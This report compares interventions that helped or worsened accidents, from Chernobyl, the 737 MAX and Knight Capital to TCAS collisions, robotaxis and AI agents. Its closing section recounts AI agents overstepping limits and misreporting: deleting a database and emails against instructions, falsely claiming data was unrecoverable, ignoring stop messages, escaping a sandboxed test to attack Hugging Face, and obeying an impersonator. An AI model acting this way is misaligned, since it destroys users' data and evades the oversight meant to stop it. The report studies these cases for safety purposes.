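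If the surge had already begun, the reactor might have exploded even if nobody had pressed the button, and the rods at most made the explosion earlier or larger. If the rods started the surge, the reactor would have survived that moment without the button press. But the crew would still have had to shut the reactor down, and the automatic shutdown used the same rods.

An earlier automatic shutdown would probably not have helped either. The crew had disabled a system that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine lost its steam. INSAG wrote in 1986 that this system would have saved the reactor, but withdrew the claim in 1992, saying that the automatic shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier, at the start of the test.

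The remedies addressed both explanations. Engineers lengthened the absorbers, removed the water columns below the graphite and installed a shutdown system that takes less than 2.5 seconds. They also added absorbers to the core to weaken the effect of steam, and doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods. In the three models, a reactor with these changes shuts down quickly from the same starting conditions.

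### Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, could push the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down. The pilots could reverse the movement with electric switches on their control columns, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

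The crew could stop MCAS with two cut-off switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. This also disabled the pilots' own electric switches, so they had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The cut-off kept MCAS from moving the stabiliser any further but left it where MCAS had put it.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew from Bali to Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the captain compared the instruments and handed the controls to the first officer. After MCAS had pushed the nose down three times, the captain cut power to the trim motor. He briefly switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely about an hour and a half after takeoff.

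The same aircraft crashed the next morning with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the electric switches but did not use the cut-off. After he handed control to the first officer, the corrections became too short to offset MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The two flights are close to a natural experiment because they involved the same aircraft and the same faulty sensor. They suggest that the cut-off can prevent a crash when the crew use it in time. But the crews were different, and the first crew had help from a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit.

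Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew did use the cut-off. According to the April 2019 preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, MCAS first moved the stabiliser about 80 seconds after take-off. The table shows the stabiliser's position in the units on the cockpit scale, where a lower number means the stabiliser is pushing the nose further down.

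| Time after MCAS first acted | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS begins its first push | 4.6, falling to 2.1 |
| About 20 s | MCAS pushes again, after a short correction by the pilots | Down to 0.4 |
| 28 s | The pilots correct for about nine seconds | Up to 2.3 |
| About 37 s | The crew use the cut-off | 2.3 |
| About 1 min 50 s | The first officer tries the hand wheel and says it isn't working | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
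| 3 min 11 s | With the motor back on, the pilots make two brief corrections | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 3 min 20 s | MCAS pushes once more | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 3 min 44 s | The recording ends | |

When the crew stopped MCAS by cutting off the motor, the stabiliser was still about halfway between its lowest position and the position it had held before MCAS acted. The engines remained at take-off power, and the aircraft soon exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. At high speed, air pressure on the tail makes the hand wheel much harder to turn, particularly while the pilots are pulling back on their controls, and the crew could not use it to reverse MCAS's last movements.

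After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had told pilots they could use the electric switches to relieve the force on the controls before using the cut-off. The order matters because, as in a saga, someone has to compensate for the steps already taken. The Ethiopian pilots' nine-second correction had raised the stabiliser by 1.9 units. At the same rate, about 11 more seconds would have brought it back to 4.6 units. If the pilots had realised how much more correction the aircraft needed, they could have cut off the motor with the aircraft close to balance.

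Restoring the motor let the pilots use electric trim again, but it also restored MCAS. Their two brief corrections raised the trim by only 0.2 units, and MCAS then lowered it by 1.3. If they had left the motor off, the aircraft would probably have stayed in the air somewhat longer, since it had been climbing slowly while both pilots pulled on the controls. It is much less certain that they could have slowed down, turned the trim wheel by hand and landed.

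The flights also differed in ways unrelated to the cut-off. Addis Ababa's airport is more than 2,300 metres above sea level, while Bali's is on the coast. The Ethiopian sensor was wrong by nearly 60 degrees. The Ethiopian cockpit had no third pilot, and the crew had less time between the first push and the loss of control. Boeing had published instructions after the first crash, which gave the Ethiopian crew one advantage over the Lion Air crews, who had never heard of MCAS.

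Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, gave MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was central but said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time. It criticised the report for paying too little attention to the crew's failure to control the speed. The two positions are compatible, since the aircraft should not have had the fault even if a good crew might have survived it.

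### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, engineers at the US brokerage Knight Capital tried to stop a software fault by removing the newest code, and the fault spread. Knight used a program on eight servers to divide customers' share orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July, a technician had installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth.

The new code reused a flag, a setting that had once switched on a discontinued function still present on all eight servers. An order with the flag ran the new code on the seven updated servers, but ran the old function on the eighth. The old function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

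The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, from the US financial markets regulator, states that Knight was processing 212 small customer orders when its system began sending out millions. In a summary of the case, the SEC gives these figures for the first 45 minutes of trading:

- more than 4 million orders sent to the market
- more than 397 million shares traded
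- several billion dollars in positions that Knight did not want
- an eventual loss of more than $460 million

That is an average of about 19,000 market orders for each customer order, or nearly 1,500 a second.

While this was happening, the engineers looked for the cause in the live system. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. But they left the other step of the update in place, so customers' orders still arrived with the flag set, and the old function started on those servers too.

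The old version had worked only because nobody was sending it the flag. Rolling back, often a sensible response, was therefore safe only if the engineers also cleared the flag or rejected the orders that carried it. Disconnecting all eight servers from the market would have worked even if nobody understood the fault, but it would have interrupted service to customers.

If nobody had intervened, the eighth server would have kept sending unwanted orders while the other seven worked normally. If customers' orders were spread evenly, removing the code from those seven raised the share of new flagged orders that triggered the fault from one in eight to all of them. The total loss did not necessarily grow eightfold, because the eighth server had already been sending unwanted orders, and the loss also depended on share prices and on how Knight got rid of the shares.

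There is very good evidence that the engineers made things worse by removing the code, but the published totals don't show how much this added to the losses, because they don't separate the losses before and after the removal. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the account.

### Which comparisons are most convincing

The Knight Capital case has the strongest counterfactual evidence of the four. The seven servers provide a before-and-after comparison within the same event, and the program's rules explain why the change caused the fault. Someone with the code and a record of the orders could rerun both versions. The main unknown is the size of the extra loss.

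The decision to cut back the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island ranks a close second. The pumps were working and could supply far more water than was escaping through the valve. The claim still depends on a calculation of what would have happened with the pumps left on, but the margin is so large that a moderate error wouldn't change the answer. The pump restart would rank much lower, because it both cooled and damaged the core.

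The third case is the 737 MAX. The flight recorder shows that MCAS moved the stabiliser after the Ethiopian crew switched the motor back on, so that step clearly made the immediate situation worse. It doesn't show that they would have landed otherwise. The two Lion Air flights are useful evidence about an early cut-off, but they provide little evidence about a late one at high speed.

The evidence is weakest for Chernobyl, though it is probably the most famous example of a shutdown that made things worse. Inserting the control rods could certainly speed up the chain reaction, and it probably did that night. But the surge may have begun before the crew pressed the shutdown button, the models' results differ by a factor of more than 20, and the crew had no obviously safe way to shut the reactor down.

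All four cases are also subject to selection bias, because investigators usually write long reports only when something has gone badly wrong. The safe Lion Air flight is in an official report because the same aircraft crashed the next day. The crew of the safe flight had not mentioned the cut-off in their maintenance log, so without the crash there would be very little record of their success. Davis-Besse attracted far more attention after Three Mile Island than before it.

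Accident reports over-represent bad outcomes, whether or not anyone intervened. The second Lion Air crew did not use the cut-off, and their flight also led to a long report. Such reports leave out most of the occasions when an operator pressed a stop button and the machine stopped without incident. They can show how an intervention causes harm, but estimating how often it does would also require counting the uneventful stops.

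## Operating records and risk assessments

Accident reports don't give the total number of emergency stops, so they can't show how often stopping ends badly. If investigators reported 100 stops that ended badly, that would be half of all stops if operators made 200 in the same years, but only one in 2,000 if they made 200,000. A full comparison would also need data on emergencies in which nobody intervened.

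Such a count is not possible for nuclear accidents. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, concluded that power stations had had too few serious accidents to produce statistics on how operators respond to them. A count is more feasible in aviation, because there are millions of flights a year, and pilots' reports and radar recordings also cover flights that end normally.

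### Rejected take-offs

In a rejected take-off, the crew abandon the take-off and brake. They set the rule for this decision before each departure by working out a speed called V1. This is the highest speed from which the aircraft can stop within the distance given in its flight manual, and the lowest from which it can safely take off within the manual's distance after an engine failure. A crew member or an automatic voice calls out V1 during the take-off run. If the crew have not begun to stop by then, they should continue unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly.

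Many airlines also require crews to reject the take-off for any fault that occurs below about 80 or 100 knots. Between that speed and V1, crews reject it only for an engine failure or a problem that affects the handling of the aircraft. Most modern aircraft suppress minor warnings from about 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet, so that a trivial fault doesn't prompt a dangerous stop.

In *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, van Es (2010) of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR estimated from pilots' reports that crews reject about one take-off in 1,800, and that almost 90 per cent of these rejections happen below 100 knots. He also collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. According to his chart, there were fewer than 2.5 of these per 10 million take-offs. Since 10 million take-offs would include about 5,600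 rejections, fewer than one rejection in 2,000 led to an accident or incident in his collection. Rejecting a take-off is therefore usually safe, and most of the danger comes from doing it late.

About 120 of the 135 aircraft did not stop on the runway. That proportion can't be applied to all late rejections, because crews who stop in time are less likely to appear in a collection of accidents and serious incidents. A runway is often longer than the aircraft needs, which leaves some room to stop even after V1. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 737 whose first officer rejected the take-off after V1 because he believed the aircraft was unsafe to fly. The aircraft stopped 500 metres before the end of a 3,000-metre runway, with no injuries or damage.

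Masson's *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun* quotes a case from London Gatwick in June 2024. On hearing the V1 call, a first officer pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving his hand to the control column. He briefly pushed them forward again, then rejected the take-off. He could not explain his actions. Restoring the thrust used up runway that he then needed for stopping. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left, and its brakes caught fire.

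### How many crews should have continued

Van Es also judged whether each crew had been right to reject the take-off:

| Judgement | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Should have continued | 51% | 44% |
| Right to reject | 33% | 32% |
| Unknown | 16% | 24% |

Over the whole period, this comes to about 64 crews who should have continued, 44 who were right to stop and 27 unclear cases. Van Es gives no criteria more detailed than the general rule that a crew should continue after V1 unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly. He acknowledges that he judged with hindsight and that most of the pilots believed they were doing the right thing.

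In one of his examples, a tyre burst while a captain was taking off from Frankfurt. The captain heard a loud bang, felt severe vibration and decided that the aircraft could not fly. He said later that he had never experienced such vibration. In the later period, engine problems accounted for 31 per cent of the take-offs that crews should have continued, and wheels or tyres for 25 per cent.

The verdict is most convincing for a single engine failure, because V1 is defined so that the aircraft can still take off after one. It is weaker for unexplained vibration, where it relies on a comparison with a flight that never took place. If the crews in all 27 unclear cases were right to stop, right decisions would outnumber wrong ones by 71 to 64.

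A late rejection is right when the aircraft can't fly, for example because several engines have failed or the nose won't lift. OPSGROUP's *Go No Go Why Are We Rejecting Above V1* cites a 2017 accident in which an MD-83 airliner's elevator, the part of the tail that raises the nose, had jammed. The crew could not detect this until the aircraft was moving fast. They rejected the take-off after V1 and ran off the end of the runway, but more slowly than if they had continued.

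Some rejections were late only because crews took time to act. In 17 per cent of the earlier cases and 11 per cent of the later ones, the crew decided before V1 to stop but began stopping after it. In a 1970 simulator study by the airline Qantas, 35 per cent of pilots took more than two seconds to act after the first call that an engine had failed. An aircraft gains 3 to 6 knots a second at this stage, so a three-second delay adds 9 to 18 knots.

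Handing over control adds to the delay, as in the takeover experiments with drivers. After simulator trials, Boeing recommended that the captain both call and carry out every rejected take-off. The original evidence was thin because the first officer did both in only six trials, but Boeing became more confident after an airline tested a large group of its own pilots.

In training material published in 1993, the industry urged crews to respect V1. The rate of accidents and serious incidents after late rejected take-offs then fell by about 25 per cent, but the share of wrong decisions hardly changed. Van Es does not credit the training with the fall, because engines, tyres and maintenance may also have improved, and more aircraft held back minor warnings.

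### Collision alerts and the Überlingen accident

Rejecting a take-off usually affects only one aircraft, but avoiding a mid-air collision can depend on two crews who can't see each other's instruments. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that works independently of air traffic control. It tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and, if a collision threatens, gives the crew a command such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

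Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other at the same height. One crew is told to climb and the other to descend, and each has time to move 500 feet before they meet. If both crews obey, the aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart. If one crew obeys and the other stays level, they pass 500 feet apart. But if the crew told to climb descends instead, both aircraft go down 500 feet and are still at the same height. In that case, they would have passed 500 feet apart if the crew that obeyed had stayed level.

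This happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at about 36,000 feet. The timeline combines the account that Learmount wrote for the magazine FlightGlobal with an appendix to the official investigation:

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 s | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
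| 36 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend; both aircraft descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 13 s | The 757 crew tell the controller that they are following a TCAS descent |
| 8 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The BFU transcript shows that someone in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out the climb command and someone else said the controller was guiding them down. Learmount suggests that the controller's second call may have confirmed the crew's decision to keep descending.

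Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided. If either had stayed at 36,000 feet while the other descended, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. Either TCAS or the controller's late order would therefore probably have prevented the collision on its own.

The remedy was to give one source of commands priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, puts TCAS commands before everything except fundamentals such as not hitting the ground. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from Switzerland's aviation office, FOCA, also says pilots must obey these commands at once, even if the controller has told them something else. The reason for this rule is that TCAS coordinates the commands to both aircraft, and a controller who doesn't know about those commands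 may contradict one of them. The rule therefore makes sense even if TCAS is no better than a controller at choosing a manoeuvre.

### How often pilots follow the alerts

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) is based on a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and include 1,084 encounters in which at least one crew received a TCAS command. In 172 of these encounters, both crews received a command, so the Überlingen problem could arise in about one encounter in six.

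FlightGlobal reports that, under the stricter of the two methods, only 38 per cent of pilots were following the first command correctly after eight seconds, and 33 per cent were doing the opposite. Under the second method, 55 per cent were following the command, 31 per cent were following it too weakly, 4 per cent were overdoing it, 9 per cent were not responding and only 1 per cent were doing the opposite.

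The second method allows time for the pilot to react and the aircraft to change direction. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute when TCAS commands it to climb at the same rate. If the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react and then pulls up at the standard acceleration, the aircraft will only just have levelled off eight seconds after the command. Michalski and Drozdowski think the stricter method may count too many responses as opposite, but they say that settling which method is better would require data from the aircraft themselves.

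Compliance with climb and descend commands was poor by either method. Even by the second, only about a third of pilots followed them correctly after eight seconds, compared with more than 60 per cent for level-off commands. In an earlier survey of 3,800 pilots, EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots had not followed 15 per cent of the alerts, most often because they could see the other aircraft.

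Michalski and Drozdowski also measured how far apart the aircraft passed vertically in the closest encounters. These are the averages by the second method, with the number of cases in brackets:

| Pilot's response | Command to climb | Command to descend |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 625 ft (2) | 393 ft (5) |
| Followed it weakly | No cases | 336 ft (3) |
| Did not respond | 297 ft (17) | 250 ft (9) |
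| Did the opposite | 129 ft (1) | 69 ft (1) |

The pattern is expected, but with so few cases it could be partly chance. Michalski and Drozdowski did not estimate how far apart the aircraft would have passed without TCAS, so the table can't show how often a pilot's response led to a worse outcome than no response would have.

The results for level-off commands show how misleading such a table can be. By the stricter method, pilots counted as doing the opposite of one such command passed an average of 872 feet from the other aircraft, compared with 615 feet for those who obeyed. Most of the pilots in the first group were probably just slow to respond. TCAS often gives this command when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards a level 1,000 feet from the other one. If the pilot levels off there as planned, the aircraft pass safely, even if the pilot was still climbing or descending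 eight seconds after the command.

### Reversing a command

Later TCAS software deals better with a crew who don't comply. If both aircraft are descending, it can change the complying crew's command from descend to climb. Neither crew received such a reversal at Überlingen.

A reversal has its own point of no return, because the aircraft must first stop a manoeuvre already under way. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* quotes the BFU's finding that the 757 reached a descent rate of about 2,600 feet a minute. At that rate, a pilot who reacted to a reversal within two seconds and pulled up at the standard acceleration would lose about another 200 feet before starting to climb. If the reversal comes too late, the aircraft may still be descending when it meets the other.

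More than half of pilots also failed to respond correctly when TCAS reversed or strengthened its first command, according to Michalski and Drozdowski. TCAS can correct for one crew's mistake only if the other crew changes direction quickly, which seems far from certain given these figures.

### Errors of commission

Operating records don't help much with accidents that have hardly ever happened. For these, engineers use risk assessments that combine the estimated probabilities of each failure along the way. Engineers distinguish errors of omission, in which an operator fails to take a necessary action, from errors of commission, in which an operator takes a wrong action, such as turning down the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island. Omissions are easier to assess because a procedure lists the steps an operator could miss, but no list covers every wrong action an operator might take.

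Fleming, Silady and Hannaman (1979), in *Treatment of Operator Actions in the HTGR Risk Assessment Study*, examined a gas-cooled reactor whose core heats up slowly after it loses cooling. They listed operator actions during such an accident and marked whether each one raises or lowers the risk. The table gives a selection:

| Time into the accident | Action | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Shut down the reactor by hand | Lowers |
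| 0–5 hours | Start an auxiliary boiler to help cool the core | Lowers |
| 5 hours | Errors that stop the auxiliary cooling from starting | Raises |
| 5–20 hours | Repair and restart the cooling systems | Lowers |
| 35 hours | Close the containment valves by hand | Lowers |
| 210–310 hours | Inject helium and nitrogen to prevent burning | Lowers |

The deliberate rescue attempts all lower the risk, but this is partly a result of the method. Fleming and colleagues calculated the chance that operators complete an action within the available time t as

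P(t) = P₀(1 − e^(−t/T))

where T is the average response time and P₀ is the highest probability that the operators can reach however long they have. For starting a diesel generator by hand, they took P₀ as 0.98, T as 15 minutes and t as 20 minutes, which gives a 72 per cent chance of success. The other 28 per cent counts as the operators not having started the generator in time. In this formula, an attempt to help can succeed or fail, but it can't do damage.

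Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the accident causes 100 units of harm if nobody acts and none if the operators succeed. With a 72 per cent chance of success, the expected harm is 28 units. Now suppose the 28 per cent chance of failure includes a 5 per cent chance of a wrong action that makes the accident ten times as harmful. The expected harm rises to 73 units (23 from the other failures and 50 from wrong actions). Intervening is still better than doing nothing, but by much less than the formula implies. If wrong actions made the accident more than about 15 times as harmful, doing nothing would be better.

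Fleming and colleagues were aware of the gap. They named errors of commission, including those that compound an accident, as apparently the most important class of actions whose omission could make a study underestimate risk. They also gave four examples of actions that worsen an accident:

- An operator opens a vent valve too quickly and blows out the filter, which lets out more radioactivity.
- Someone leaves clamps on the reactor's relief valves after a test, and the valves can't open when the pressure rises.
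- An operator isolates a leak successfully and then opens a drain valve by mistake, so that radioactivity escapes.
- An operator starts the auxiliary cooling before shutting the reactor down, and the core produces more heat than the cooling can remove.

In the last example, the operator takes a necessary step out of sequence, as the computer did when it closed the cooling-water valve before the catalyst valve. Fleming and colleagues thought their reactor would tolerate many such errors because its core heats up so slowly that operators have hours to correct them.

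A draft American standard from the 1970s had a similar gap. It proposed that reactor designers should not rely on operators to act in the first 10 or 20 minutes of an emergency, depending on its severity. Bott and Haas point out that, to keep the problem tractable, its drafters left out the possible irreversible consequences of wrong actions. A longer wait gives operators more time to diagnose the fault, but they may still get it wrong.

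### Operators who did not stop

Warnings about harmful interventions can encourage people to leave a process running when they should stop it. *Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated*, a case study from the hydrogen-safety website H2Tools, describes an operator whose plant had a runaway chemical reaction. The written procedures allowed him to shut the plant down without asking anyone, and his training had covered this. He did not do so as temperature and pressure rose quickly. The plant released flammable material, which exploded, injuring people and causing serious damage.

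The operator told investigators that a supervisor should have been there to make the decision. He also said investigators had often second-guessed operators who had used their authority to stop. Earlier incident reports had indeed described ways operators could have controlled the process and kept it running. Some had suggested disciplinary action, although the company never took any. Like Hank in Awad and colleagues' first study, this operator had reason to expect more blame for a bad intervention than for a missed one.

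The case study omits the plant's name, the date, how long the operator had to act, and whether a prompt shutdown would have stopped the reaction. It is therefore better evidence of why operators hesitate than of how much damage the hesitation caused.

*Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1996 collision at Shady Grove, on the Washington metro. Trains had been sliding past stations on icy rails, and a driver asked for permission to switch off the automatic speed control but did not get it. His train slid into the station and hit a stationary train. Whether he could have prevented the collision by driving manually is still debated. At Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, a signaller did not react in time when a train passed a red signal, and 31 people died in the collision that followed.

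Accident investigators can make operators more likely to hesitate before shutting down a plant. After a shutdown, investigators have time to look for a response that would have kept the plant running, and they may well find one. The operator had to choose without knowing whether such a response existed. Investigators can still use what they find to improve training, but they should also say whether stopping was reasonable given what the operator knew. Otherwise the next operator may read the report as advice to wait.

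## Incidents and tests with robotaxis and AI agents

A driverless taxi has no operator on board who might hesitate over a stop. Its software brakes and then selects the next action, sometimes with help from remote staff. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise taxi moved off after a crash without waiting for human input. In 2025, Waymo taxis in the same city blocked traffic while waiting for remote staff, who had more requests than they could handle.

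### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching about 7 miles an hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

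Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a minor collision, because a car that stands in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles and may be hit by one. The shutdown therefore had two steps, stopping and then pulling over, and the second did the harm. A half-finished shutdown would have been safer here, unlike in the case of the chemical reactor whose computer closed only the water valve.

The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data for Cruise, and its findings appeared in January 2024 with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. A side camera had the woman's legs in view from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as part of a person. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that there had been some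 kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over is reasonable after a light side impact with nobody nearby. The mistake was to treat that description of the crash as certain. Suppose staying in the lane carries a one-in-1,000 chance that another vehicle will seriously injure someone, and moving is certain to cause serious injury if a person is under the car. Moving is then the worse choice if the chance that someone is under the car exceeds one in 1,000. A chance that high would be hard to rule out after a collision with something the software has lost track of.

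Cruise had remote staff who could assist its cars, but none of them ordered the pull-over. The car began pulling over within seconds of stopping, before anyone at Cruise could have watched the video and understood what had happened.

The baseline is much clearer than in most accidents because the car had already stopped. If it had stayed where it was, the woman would not have been dragged. It is harder to say how much of her injury came from the dragging and how much from the two impacts before it.

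California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public roads and that the company had misrepresented their safety. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that a car would stay put after a similar crash. A year later, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted filing a false crash report that left out the dragging. Engineers reading an account that ended at the first stop would have learned that the car braked hard for a person thrown in front of it, and would have had no reason to change what it did next.

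### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of cars on the roads, and some of them stopped at junctions and stayed there. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

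Waymo explained the delays in a blog post three days after the power cut began. Its cars can recognise a dark traffic signal and treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, however, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

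A small change in the number of requests can have a large effect on the wait, even if each request is sensible on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 60 in all. If the cars send 40 a minute, hardly any have to wait. If a power cut raises this to 90, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will stand still for ten minutes.

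Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was smaller. It planned to give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. When it suspended the service, it had the cars park and brought them back to their depots in waves, which is more orderly than leaving each car where it was.

The Waymo congestion is weaker evidence than the Cruise crash that a cautious stop can cause harm. The explanation is Waymo's own, and it is unclear whether the outcome would have been better overall if the cars had crossed without waiting for confirmation. There would have been less congestion, but some of the confirmations may have prevented a wrong move, and Waymo did not say how often the remote workers disagreed with the car.

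The two events also suggest opposite design choices. Checking with a person before moving off would probably have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the woman, but during the power cut these checks held up traffic. A car can wait ten minutes for an answer with little downside if it is stationary and someone may be underneath, but not if it is in the middle of a busy junction, particularly when hundreds of other cars are waiting too.

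### Software agents that people tried to stop

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as sorting a mailbox, editing a program or filling in forms on a website. Many of these steps have lasting effects, and the agent has usually done some of the work by the time someone stops it.

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database after he had told it to make no further changes. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried the rollback function and recovered it. His instruction had come in time, but nothing in the software enforced it.

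In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, described being unable to stop an AI agent promptly. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. It started deleting them without waiting. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and ended the program there. She thought the agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed a long history to save space.

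Yue's messages failed because the agent treated them as more text to consider, whereas ending the program did not depend on how the agent interpreted it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) calls a related problem in the software used to build agents an "enforcement gap" and proposes a gate to close it.

Stopping a group of agents may also require finding out who is running them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of their hacking abilities. They were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate and got onto the internet, where about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt dangerous systems, notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, Hugging Face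 could protect its own computers, but it would not have known which company to ask to switch the agents off.

In all these cases, the agent did the damage and any stop limited it. None shows a late or partial stop making the outcome worse than no stop would have. Yue lost emails because the agent kept going, and she would have lost more if she had not reached her computer.

Perez does describe a shutdown that did harm, but the harm came from the agent obeying someone with no right to stop it. A stranger changed his display name to match that of the agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down promptly and completely, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The owner would clearly have been better off if the agent had ignored the stranger.

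Stopping an AI agent late could plausibly do harm. In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, an agent sells a person's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent doesn't reverse the completed sales, and reversing them by hand is slow and costly. If the agent was selling one holding to buy another, a stop between the two trades might leave the owner with neither.

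An early warning would help. Perez cites *SafetyDrift*, by Dhodapkar and Pishori, in which a simple monitor caught about 95 per cent of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. How long that gives a person to read the alarm, work out what the agent is doing and stop it depends on the length of each step. They would have about 18 seconds if each step takes five seconds, but less than two if each takes half a second, which is less than the average driver needs to take over a car.

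### Web agents that receive new instructions

Experiments can measure what an interruption does to an agent's work, because the same task can run again without it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, did this in April 2026 with six AI models and 165 tasks on five imitation websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. Their interruptions were new instructions rather than commands to stop, and came in three kinds:

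- addition, in which the user supplies a detail missing from the original request
- revision, in which the user corrects a mistake in it
- retraction, in which the user drops a requirement

For each task, Zou and colleagues first let the agent work through the initial request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the new message 60 per cent of the way through. The agent continued from there, with the effects of its earlier actions still in place.

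The researchers judged both runs by what the user finally wanted, even though the matched run without an interruption never received the new message. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed, calculated from the paired results, with the figure for the uninterrupted run in brackets.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
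| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The interrupted runs did much better, but this is little evidence that interruption is harmless, because an agent that never learns the right date or product can hardly succeed except by luck. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that had the full instructions from the start, but these figures don't include one. The figures in brackets are highest for retraction, probably because an answer that meets an unnecessary requirement can still be correct.

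The paired results contain some possible cases of harm. Across all models and kinds of interruption, the agents failed without the message but succeeded with it in 763 of the 2,970 pairs, and succeeded without it but failed with it in 70. Those 70 are about 2 per cent of all pairs, but about one in five of the 335 pairs in which the agents succeeded without the message.

Some of that loss may be chance. An AI agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time under the same conditions, and Zou and colleagues do not report how often this happened. If one in five successes would have failed on a second attempt anyway, the interruptions caused none of the loss. Repeating the uninterrupted runs would show how much of it was chance.

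In a typical error, the agent accepted the new instruction but did not undo the work based on the old one. In one task, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to a university. The user then asked it to use Randyland, an art attraction in the city, as the starting point instead. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer still described the old route. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and recalculated the route on the website.

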